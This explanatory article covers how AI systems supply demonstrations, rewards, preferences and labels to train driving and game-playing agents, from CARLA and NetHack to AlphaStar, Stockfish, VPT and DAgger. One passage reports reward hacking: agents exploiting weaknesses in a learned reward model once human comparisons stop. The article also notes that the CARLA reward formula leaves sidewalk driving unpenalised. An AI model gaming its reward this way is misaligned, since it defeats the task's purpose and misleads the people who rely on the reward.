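# AI-generated feedback in the training of self-driving vehicles and game-playing agents

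## How one AI system can train another

AI feedback is a training signal that one AI system produces for another. For self-driving vehicles and game-playing agents, it may be a demonstration of the task, a score for an attempt, a preference between two attempts, a program that computes a reward, or a new task to practise. Researchers have trained agents this way since the 2010s, when the teachers were specialised game-playing systems and simulated drivers. By 2026, the teacher or judge is often a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input.

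Developers use one AI system to train another mainly because it costs less than relying on people. An agent may need millions of attempts to learn, far more than people could demonstrate or grade, and an AI system can respond to all of them. The drawback is that its errors are consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias", whereas human feedback is usually described as high-noise and low-bias. Human graders disagree with one another, but much of the disagreement averages out over many labels. An AI grader with a flawed standard for good driving will make the same mistake on every clip, and the agent will learn it.

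### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Training changes an agent's policy, the part that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. For a simulated car, the observation might be a camera image and the current speed, and the action might be a setting for steering, throttle and brake. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy a demonstrator's actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns by trial and error to collect more reward, a number the agent receives after each action.

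*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) tested both imitation and reinforcement learning on the same task, driving across a simulated town to a destination. For imitation, the team collected about 14 hours of driving and trained a network to predict the driver's action from a camera image and a command, such as a left turn at the next intersection. A known weakness of this approach is drift. A good driver rarely leaves the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back into it, and a policy that makes one small error can end up in situations missing from its training data. The team therefore disturbed the steering at random moments during recording so that the data would include recoveries.

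Their RL agent had no recordings, only this reward *r* at each step:

$$r = -1000\,\Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

The symbol Δ marks the change since the previous step, *d* is the remaining distance to the goal in kilometres, *v* is the speed in km/h, *c* is the accumulated collision damage, and *s* and *o* are the fractions of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. The car gains 1 point for getting one metre closer to the goal and loses 1 point for sliding halfway onto the sidewalk. But the formula scores only *changes* in overlap, so the car regains that point when it returns to the road. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, even a long drive along the sidewalk therefore brings no net penalty for the overlap.

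With traffic on the streets, the imitation policy completed 83% of trips in the training town and the reinforcement learning (RL) policy completed 7%, even though the RL agent had trained for the equivalent of 12 days. In a new town, the figures were 38% and 2%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the RL policy's poor results to the brittleness of RL, the difficulty of city driving and the lack of the data augmentation used for the imitation policy. They do not cite the reward formula as a cause.

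*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained to find the staircase to the next level of the dungeon game NetHack within 1,000 steps. An agent received 100 points for reaching the staircase and lost 0.001 points for each action that did not advance the game clock, such as walking into a wall. After a billion steps of training, success rates ranged from 50% to 80%, depending on the game character. The agents also learned to kick in locked doors, even though kicking can injure the character. When the task was to find the Oracle, which lies deeper in the dungeon, they failed in all but one lucky episode. A reward that arrives only at the end does not distinguish a promising search from a hopeless one, and much of the work on AI feedback in games is an attempt to give agents useful feedback before they reach the goal.

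### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "AI feedback" comes from work on chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmful answers. People wrote about ten principles. The assistant first criticised and rewrote its own answers using the principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. It then produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. Another network learned to predict those choices, and its output became the reward for reinforcement learning (RL). Bai and colleagues named this last stage "RL from AI Feedback" (RLAIF), by analogy with RL from human feedback (RLHF). People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

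*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels directly with human ones on text summarization and dialogue. Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the test of harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-trained model's answers harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. The paper estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. People, rather than the model that produced the labels, judged the final models in these tests. In several of the driving and game studies, the same model both gave the feedback and judged the result.

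A car's steering changes what its cameras see a moment later, so an early error can affect everything that follows. A chatbot does not change the world around it in this way when it writes a sentence.

### The forms of feedback and when they enter

One AI system can help train another by proposing tasks before the agent has done anything. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a few sample tasks for the building game Minecraft and asked for more. After removing duplicates, they had 302 new tasks. In driving, the equivalent is choosing which traffic situations the car should practise.

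The next step is usually imitation learning from demonstrations. One AI system, the teacher, drives or plays, and the student learns to produce the same actions. The teacher can also provide labels during training. As the student drives, the teacher labels each situation the student gets into with the action the student should have taken. This directly addresses the drift problem because the labels cover the student's own mistakes. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and the student is usually the smaller network.

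A language model writes the reward code, a function like the CARLA formula above, before RL begins. The function then runs at every step without calling the model again. The designers can ask for a revision after seeing how the agent behaves.

Preferences can be collected only once there are recordings of play or driving to compare. A judge chooses between two recorded attempts, and a reward model, a network that outputs a reward, is trained on many such choices before it is used to guide reinforcement learning (RL). Motif, a method for training NetHack agents, works this way with a language model as the judge.

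An AI judge can also give scores during RL itself, after every attempt or even every step. Lee and colleagues tested a version for text in which the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10. They weight each possible rating by the probability the judge assigns to it, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5, and they rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. The advantage is that the judge scores the policy's current behaviour, whereas a reward model learns from the behaviour of an early policy and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The disadvantage is that a large model has to run throughout training. Scores also have uses outside RL, such as choosing which drives to learn from, and Waymo's Critic, a model that evaluates the company's driving system, belongs to this family of methods.

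### From preferences to a reward

The step from "this clip is better" to a number has a standard solution, and it reached chatbots from games and robotics. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. They fitted a reward model to the answers with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

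$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers clip A to clip B. $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, each summed over the steps of the clip. Suppose the model gives clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.73$$

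Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference counts. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions match the judge's choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the judge's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if it picks B, in which case the adjustment moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Lee and colleagues train on soft labels, such as 60% to 40%, which can record the judge's uncertainty. A reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, fits this label exactly.

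If the judge picks A every time, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between the clips' predicted rewards widens, so the data show which clip ranks higher but not by how much. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) treats the scale as arbitrary and resets it every 100,000 steps, since RL is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Christiano and colleagues added a different safeguard by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

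With this method, the researchers used about an hour of human feedback to train an agent to drive with the flow of traffic in an Atari game. They saw no obvious way to write a reward for this behaviour by hand. They also found that the comparisons had to continue throughout training. Otherwise, the agent learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

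When an AI replaces the human judge, the formula stays the same, but the reward model learns to predict the AI's preferences instead of a person's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the AI's preference probability as a proxy for the human one and examines how closely the two match and how bias in the proxy affects later training. Some of that bias is unrelated to quality. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two candidates influenced the AI's choice, especially with small models, so they asked twice with the order reversed and averaged the answers.

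### What counts as AI feedback

AI feedback is a judgement from a separately trained system, such as a teacher or judge. A game's own score is not AI feedback, although software computes it, and neither is a driving metric that applies fixed rules about collisions and lane boundaries. Plain self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, doesn't involve AI feedback either, because the rules of the game decide who wins. The statistical review draws a similar distinction for language models, between AI-generated preferences and rewards that someone can check externally.

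The newsletter Interconnects proposed a broader category, "computational feedback", for any computed measure of success, including whether code passes its tests. The name is reasonable, but the category would group game scores with a language model's ratings, which fail in quite different ways.

Some cases sit on the line:

- In the CARLA study, the main text attributes the demonstrations to human drivers, but the supplement says that an automated driver provided 80% of them. It knew the positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights. This is teaching by a machine, though apparently not by one that had learned to drive.
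- Küttler and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar situations in NetHack, computed from how badly one network predicts the output of a fixed random network. The bonus raised the monk's success at finding the staircase by about 14 percentage points and lowered the wizard's by about 13. A network produces this intrinsic reward, meaning a reward on top of the game's own, but it holds no view about good play.
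- Bai and colleagues point out that even in RLHF the immediate reward comes from an AI model. The preferences behind it are human, so RLHF is better kept apart.
- In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model, at the same stage of training, as the policy at the start of RL. The "other" AI system is then other only in its role.

The sensible test in all of these is where the judgement originated. Whether a neural network happened to deliver it matters less.

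### Testing in open and closed loop

In open-loop testing, a driving model predicts what to do from recorded sensor data, and the tester compares the prediction with the recording. In closed-loop testing, the model's actions are carried out and affect what happens next. Open-loop tests are easy to run and can use real camera images, but they can be badly misleading. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that a model that ignored its cameras achieved state-of-the-art errors on nuScenes, a popular driving dataset where about 75% of the scenarios are trivial straight driving.

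NAVSIM is a compromise between the two. It uses real recordings, with about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing, and the model plans one four-second path for each sample. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. The score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise it is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). A safe and comfortable car that makes only 60% of the possible progress gets (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 83 out of 100. Human drivers average 94.8, and a car that simply holds its speed and direction gets 20.6.

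Across 151 planners, this score tracked closed-loop results better than distance from the human path did. However, the other cars in the test never react, and *BLUE* (2026) notes that the test misses errors that compound over time. The original score also ignored traffic lights, which version 2 takes into account, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). The NAVSIM paper recommends closed-loop tests in CARLA alongside its own.

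CARLA is an open-source city simulator with traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. It began with two small towns and remains a standard research platform, as *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) confirms. Unlike NAVSIM, it simulates the consequences of the car's actions, but its images are computer graphics rather than real footage.

Game agents almost always face closed-loop tests, because they are tested by playing the game. In NetHack, first released in 1987, the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels to fetch an amulet and escape with it. In 2020 Küttler and colleagues defined solving the game as winning ten times in a row with randomly drawn characters, which they thought was out of reach for the foreseeable future. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) documents how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game in September 2026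 on its third attempt, using supporting software that the model had written itself.

Minecraft is an open world of blocks to mine and build with, and it has no fixed goal or score. Long games of it remain hard for AI systems. In a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Astra got further than any earlier system, but then lost its best equipment to an exploding monster and spent hours farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,581 Minecraft tasks that code can check from the state of the game, such as crafting a gold pickaxe, and collected 1,560 creative tasks that code cannot check, such as building a haunted house. In their experiments, they estimated success on the creative tasks with the same video-language model that had supplied the reward in training. They report good agreement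 with human judgement on the subset they checked.

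## Game players taught by other game programs, 2015 to 2024

In the mid-2010s, researchers began training game-playing networks on the outputs of other game-playing programs. They usually evaluated the trained network by its game score or match results, which did not depend on the teacher program's judgment. Some studies also trained the same network without a teacher, which shows how much the teaching helped.

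### Distilling an Atari player

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) started from ten deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that had each learned one Atari game by RL. A DQN estimates a Q-value for every available action, which is the total reward to come, with later points counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A student could learn to reproduce the Q-values themselves, but one joystick movement lasts a fraction of a second and rarely changes the outcome much, so the values of good and bad actions often lie close together. A student can predict them all with small errors and still put them in the wrong order. It could also copy only the teacher's top action, but then it never learns that another action was nearly as good. Rusu and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities and trained the student to match those:

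$$L = \sum_a p_T(a)\,\ln\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}, \qquad p_T(a) = \frac{e^{q_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_b/\tau}}$$

Here $p_T(a)$ and $p_S(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action *a*, $q_a$ is the teacher's Q-value for it, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The loss *L*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Training uses the sum of *L* over all the recorded moments of play.

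Suppose the teacher's Q-values for three actions are 2.00, 1.99 and 1.95. With a temperature of 1, the teacher's probabilities are 34%, 34% and 32%, and the student learns almost nothing about which action is best. With a temperature of 0.01, the value that worked best in the study, they become 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A student that gives the actions 50%, 40% and 10% then has a loss of about 0.15, and training raises the probability of the first action and lowers the other two. Q-values needed a low temperature, whereas distillation for image classifiers usually uses a high one to soften outputs that are too confident.

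Each student learned from 500 hours of its teacher's play, less than half of what the teacher had needed. One action in twenty was random so the recordings would cover more situations, like the disturbed steering in the CARLA study. In the tests, the agents started from positions that professional human players had reached, so they could not rely on a memorised sequence of moves. The scores below are percentages of the teacher's score.

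| Student's parameters | Size relative to teacher | Average over ten games | Q*bert | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 428,000 | 25% | 108% | 130% | 79% |
| 113,000 | 7% | 102% | 131% | 49% |
| 62,000 | 4% | 84% | 108% | 21% |

A network a quarter of the teacher's size did slightly better than the teacher on average, though it did far worse in Space Invaders. Rusu and colleagues see the higher average as evidence that distillation smooths out some of the noise in what the teacher has learned. A small DQN trained directly on the game does considerably worse than a large one, so a network seems to need much less capacity to store a good policy than to find one.

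The choice of loss greatly affected the student's score. In Breakout, a full-size student reached 95% of the teacher's score by matching the teacher's probabilities, 78% by copying its top action and 34% by copying its Q-values.

Distillation helped most clearly when one network had to play several games. A DQN trained on three games at once reached 83.5% of the level of three single-game specialists, whereas a network of the same size distilled from those specialists reached 116.9%. With ten games, joint training did no better than chance on most of them in preliminary runs, while a larger distilled network averaged 89.3% of the specialists' level.

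### Kickstarting: a teacher whose influence fades

A student that only copies can correct some of its teacher's noise, but it has no means of discovering a better strategy. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added the teacher to ordinary RL:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda_k \sum_a \pi_T(a)\,\log \pi_S(a)$$

The first term is the usual RL loss, which falls as the agent collects more reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the student's action probabilities, $\pi_S$, move away from the teacher's, $\pi_T$. The student does all the playing, and the teacher affects training only through this penalty. The penalty's weight at training step *k*, $\lambda_k$, shrinks towards zero.

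The test was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. A score of 100 means human level on every task. A small teacher reached 39.7 after 10 billion frames of play, and a larger student trained with its help reached 56.9 after the same number. A network identical to the student but trained without a teacher reached 51.9, so about 12 points of the student's 17-point lead came from its larger network and 5 from the teacher's help.

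Kickstarting had a larger effect on training speed. The student reached a score of 30 after 0.13 billion frames instead of 0.99 billion, and a score of 50 after 5.3 billion instead of 8.1 billion. These figures exclude the 10 billion frames used to train the teacher. Kickstarting is worthwhile when a teacher already exists, for example when a laboratory has trained one agent and wants to try a series of new designs.

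When the teacher's weight stayed at 1 throughout training, the student ended at 41.2, just above its teacher and far below the 51.9 of the network that learned alone. The student reached 60.8 when the weight fell steadily from 1 to zero over the first 2 billion frames, and 53.1 when the same decline took 4 billion. For their main experiments, Schmitt and colleagues chose the weight using population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and copies the settings of the stronger ones to the weaker ones.

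Using a separate expert for each task raised the final score to 73.8. In one laser-tag task, the single opponent was so hard to find that neither the task's expert nor an agent without a teacher learned anything. The student still mastered the task, because another expert had learned laser tag against three opponents and the automatic tuning soon cut the failed expert's weight to zero. In a maze task, the expert remembered the layout each time it went back to a random starting point. The student received only the expert's actions, but it could not predict them without remembering the layout, so it learned to remember it too.

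Distillation remains common in driving, where students copy privileged teachers that see the simulator's exact state.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar

Two well-known DeepMind systems are borderline cases of AI feedback. AlphaGo Zero, which according to DeepMind (2017) "becomes its own teacher", trains its network on the results of a search that the same network guides. In AlphaStar, some agents train only to beat other agents.

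Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before every move, a search explores 1,600 continuations. The network's probabilities guide the search at first, and it then returns more often to the moves that turn out well. The share of visits each move receives is a better guide to good play than the network's original probability, so training uses it as the target. For example, if the network gave a move a probability of 20% and the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on it, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 75%.

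$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In this loss, *z* is the result of the game (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's prediction, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for a move and $p_a$ is the network's. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small.

The middle term of AlphaGo Zero's loss function is a distillation loss with the search as teacher. It gives the network the benefit of looking ahead, so the next search starts from better guesses. The search is the same network with more computation, not a separately trained system, and the term $(z-v)^2$ trains the network on game results, which are determined by the rules of Go. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a case of self-play that includes a distillation step.

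After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The second rating is slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which played in 2015 and also used search. On this scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins 75% of games, so the network alone was still far weaker than the search used to train it.

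*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, under the name AlphaZero. A network trained on one game does not carry over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, for example, that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

StarCraft II is a war game in which both sides act at once and see only part of the map. Self-play can cycle through strategies in this game without improving, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues replaced plain self-play with a league of twelve agents that trained for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat all opponents. Three main exploiters played only against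 the main agents and learned any strategy that beat them, even one that would fail against other opponents. Six league exploiters trained to find strategies that beat the entire league. Frozen copies of all these agents remained in the league as opponents. After adding a copy of a main exploiter, the system reset that exploiter to its starting network, which had been trained to imitate human players, so that it would look for a new weakness.

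The league also matched agents with difficult opponents more often. An opponent's share of an agent's games was proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and a larger *p* favours difficult opponents more strongly. With *p* = 1, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would meet them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its games.

An exploiter serves as a difficult opponent for the main agent, which learns from the result of the match. The game decides that result, and the exploiter neither demonstrates anything to the main agent nor scores its play. In simplified experiments on one map, the main agents reached an Elo rating of 1540 when they trained alone, 1693 with main exploiters, and 1824 when league exploiters were added. Human data made a much larger difference, and an agent trained without any reached only 149.

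The final agents played anonymously on the game's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. A version that only imitated human games ranked above 84%. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not measure whether people could find a weakness by playing the same agent repeatedly. This is a gap in the evidence because the method was designed to remove weaknesses.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the extra agents considerably increase the computation needed for training, and lists several later refinements of the league. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone for StarCraft II, though this is better evidence of AlphaStar's influence than of its current use.

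### Stockfish learns from Leela

The chess program Stockfish scores positions with a small neural network and relies on speed. On the best hardware, it can examine more than 500 million positions a second. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method, uses a much larger network and examines far fewer positions.

In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had switched to a network trained on data from Leela's games against itself. Leela gives each position a number estimating how good it is, and Stockfish's network learns to produce a similar number with far less computation. The developers' notes on the change, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), report gains of 3.6 Elo points in fast games and 2.7 in slower ones, with margins of error nearly as large (3.3 and 2.4 points).

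Stockfish 14, released later in 2021, was trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. Leela supplied most of the labels, according to a post by the programmer Connor McMonigle in the forum thread *NNUE training set generation*. In Stockfish's own tests, the new version won four times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. Its network was also larger and redesigned, so the result does not show how much Leela's labels helped.

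This example has the best evidence of continued use. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, introduced a training framework that can use more than 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. The Stockfish project reports that version 19, released later that year, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. The project measured gains of up to 46 Elo points for version 18 and up to 44 for version 19, though both releases again included many other changes.

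Stockfish is now stronger than its teacher, Leela. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. Distillation alone would be unlikely to produce such a lead, but Stockfish takes only the evaluations from Leela and adds its own search. If that search looks far enough ahead, it can presumably expose some of the errors in those evaluations, but Stockfish inherits the errors that its search can't detect.

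### A chess player without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to train a model that plays chess without search. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken about 24 years on a single processor.

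Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this to a chance of winning:

$$\text{win}\% = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A lead of one pawn (*c* = 100) gives a 59% chance of winning. The researchers then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the correct bin for each position and move. To play, the student evaluates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest expected value, without examining the opponent's replies.

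The largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, people resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs may exploit the student's occasional tactical mistakes more. In a tournament among programs, the student again rated 2299, against 2711 for the teacher at the time limit used for the labels. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the teacher. Doubling the student's size from 136 million parameters added only 40 points to its tournament rating, so a larger network of the same kind may not close the gap with the teacher.

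Students learned better when the teacher's answers were more detailed. In tests, a small student solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on the teacher's values for every legal move, and 65.7% when trained only on the teacher's best move. Much of this gap comes from the number of labels, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves and so yields about 30 labels instead of one.

Some of the student's faults come from how the teacher's evaluations were converted into labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns, and the researchers recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. The student therefore couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. For live games, the researchers added a rule that if the top five moves all scored above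 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the student played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The student does no search of its own, but under this rule it could use Stockfish's search in won positions. The student also fails to recognize draws by repetition, because its input leaves out the earlier positions of the game.

Leela's networks reached this level through self-play, without a teacher. Tested without search, they rated 2292 when they chose moves directly and 2418 when they chose by evaluating the resulting positions. The comparison is loose because these networks also receive the game's history as input and Leela's developers aim for playing strength above all. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, also distinguishes that aim from distilling a search program.

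Both approaches are still in use. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a new searchless player on the output of Stockfish 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined a Leela network that, without using search, won all five of its games against a strong human player.

### Supplying the missing key presses in Minecraft videos

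People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft play online, but the videos do not record which keys the players pressed, so a policy has no actions to imitate. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used one network to infer the missing actions so that another could learn from them.

Paid contractors played while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. An inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. If a menu opens in the next frame, for instance, the player has just pressed the key for it. A policy has a harder task because it must predict the player's next action from past frames alone. On recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

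An online search found about 270,000 hours of video. Filtering out other game modes and footage with logos or players' faces left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of it, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labels. This policy chopped down trees and made planks, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches needed for most of the game's tools, in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

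Baker and colleagues then trained a smaller version further, first on videos of the early game and then by RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. In ten-minute games, the final agent made a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, compared with 57% for the humans. RL from a random starting policy earned almost no reward. The agent acts 20 times a second through mouse and keyboard, and random play will practically never produce the 60 attack actions in a row needed to collect a single log.

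During RL, a penalty kept the agent's action probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of its starting policy. The copy served much the same purpose as the teacher in kickstarting. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games, probably because the agent lost skills that it had learned from the videos but had not yet needed.

The labelling network cannot play Minecraft. The skill came from the people in the videos, and the AI feedback supplied only the actions that the recordings lacked. Moderately accurate labels were enough. In a smaller experiment, training the labelling network on more than about 100 hours of contractor play brought little or no further improvement in the policies that learned from its labels. The researchers estimated that the necessary recordings would cost about $2,000, whereas paying people to record as much play as the web videos contained would have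 cost millions.

The finished policy worked from only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds (*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, 2024), and played without any particular goal. Early attempts to steer it with text had only a weak effect, but later game agents such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 follow instructions.

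## Driving models taught by a teacher with perfect information, 2019 to 2026

Recordings of driving usually include the driver's steering and braking, so they don't need a labelling network like the one used for the Minecraft videos. A policy that copies them still tends to drift, so it needs a teacher that can label the policy's mistakes. Such a teacher is easy to build in a simulator, which has the exact position and speed of every road user.

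### Why copying fails and how DAgger helps

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast small errors can build up. A policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the recordings cover would make about *T*ε errors in a drive of *T* steps if one error never led to another. But an error can take the car somewhere the recordings never went, and the policy may then keep making errors until the drive ends. Such a run of errors can start at any of the *T* steps and last up to *T* steps, so the expected number of errors can reach *T*²ε.

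A policy that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in a one-minute drive. If it errs once in 10,000 steps, *T*ε is 0.06 and *T*²ε is 36. The second figure is the worst case, but more recordings of the same good driving do little to prevent it.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher drives, and a first student learns to copy its actions.
2. The student drives. At each step the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, but the car follows the student's action.
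3. The developers add these newly labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and keep the student that does best in validation.

The bound on the extra errors then falls to roughly *uT*ε, where ε is the student's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and *u* is the most extra errors that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, if the teacher can always get back into the lane with at most five extra errors, the bound is 0.3 instead of 36, assuming the same error rate. After an irreversible mistake, such as a crash, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

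In a kart-racing game, a student trained by ordinary copying of a human player did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. For Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the teacher. It read the game's internal state and simulated the result of each move, while the student received only features of the last four images, its last six actions and Mario's condition, such as whether he was touching the ground. Under ordinary copying, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the teacher always jumped well before reaching them, but students trained with DAgger learned to get free.

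People are poor teachers for step 2. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) point out that people can drive well but struggle to name the right steering angle for a recorded image. A program can name the angle for every frame.

### Learning by Cheating

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, separated learning to act from learning to see. The hand-written autopilot of the CARLA simulator first drove for about four hours. A network, the privileged teacher, then learned to imitate the autopilot from an overhead map that showed the lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights exactly as they were in the simulator. The researchers rotated this map by up to 5 degrees and shifted it by up to one metre so that the teacher would learn to return to its lane.

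The student receives one forward camera image, the car's speed and a command: follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. Both networks output waypoints, the next few positions the car should pass through, and a simple controller turns these into steering, throttle and brake. The student's loss is the distance between the two sets of waypoints:

$$L = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} \lVert \tilde{w}_{c,k} - \hat{w}_{c,k} \rVert_1$$

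The student's *k*-th waypoint under command *c* is $\tilde{w}_{c,k}$, and the teacher's is $\hat{w}_{c,k}$. The sum over *c* is important because a recording of a left turn shows only a left turn, while the teacher network has a separate output for each command. From an image taken halfway through a left turn, the student can therefore also learn what to do if the command were to turn right.

Chen and colleagues tested each part of the method on routes without traffic, in a town and weather that were absent from training:

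| What the student copies | Labels for all four commands | Student drives during training | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | No | No | 20% |
| Privileged teacher | No | No | 16% |
| Privileged teacher | No | Yes | 64% |
| Privileged teacher | Yes | No | 96% |
| Privileged teacher | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Replacing the autopilot with a privileged teacher did not help by itself. The gain came from labels for commands the driver had not received and for situations the student had created, and no recording contains such labels. The 20% is also a weak baseline, because Chen and colleagues recorded driving without disturbing the steering. An earlier imitation policy trained with such disturbances completed 92% of the same trips.

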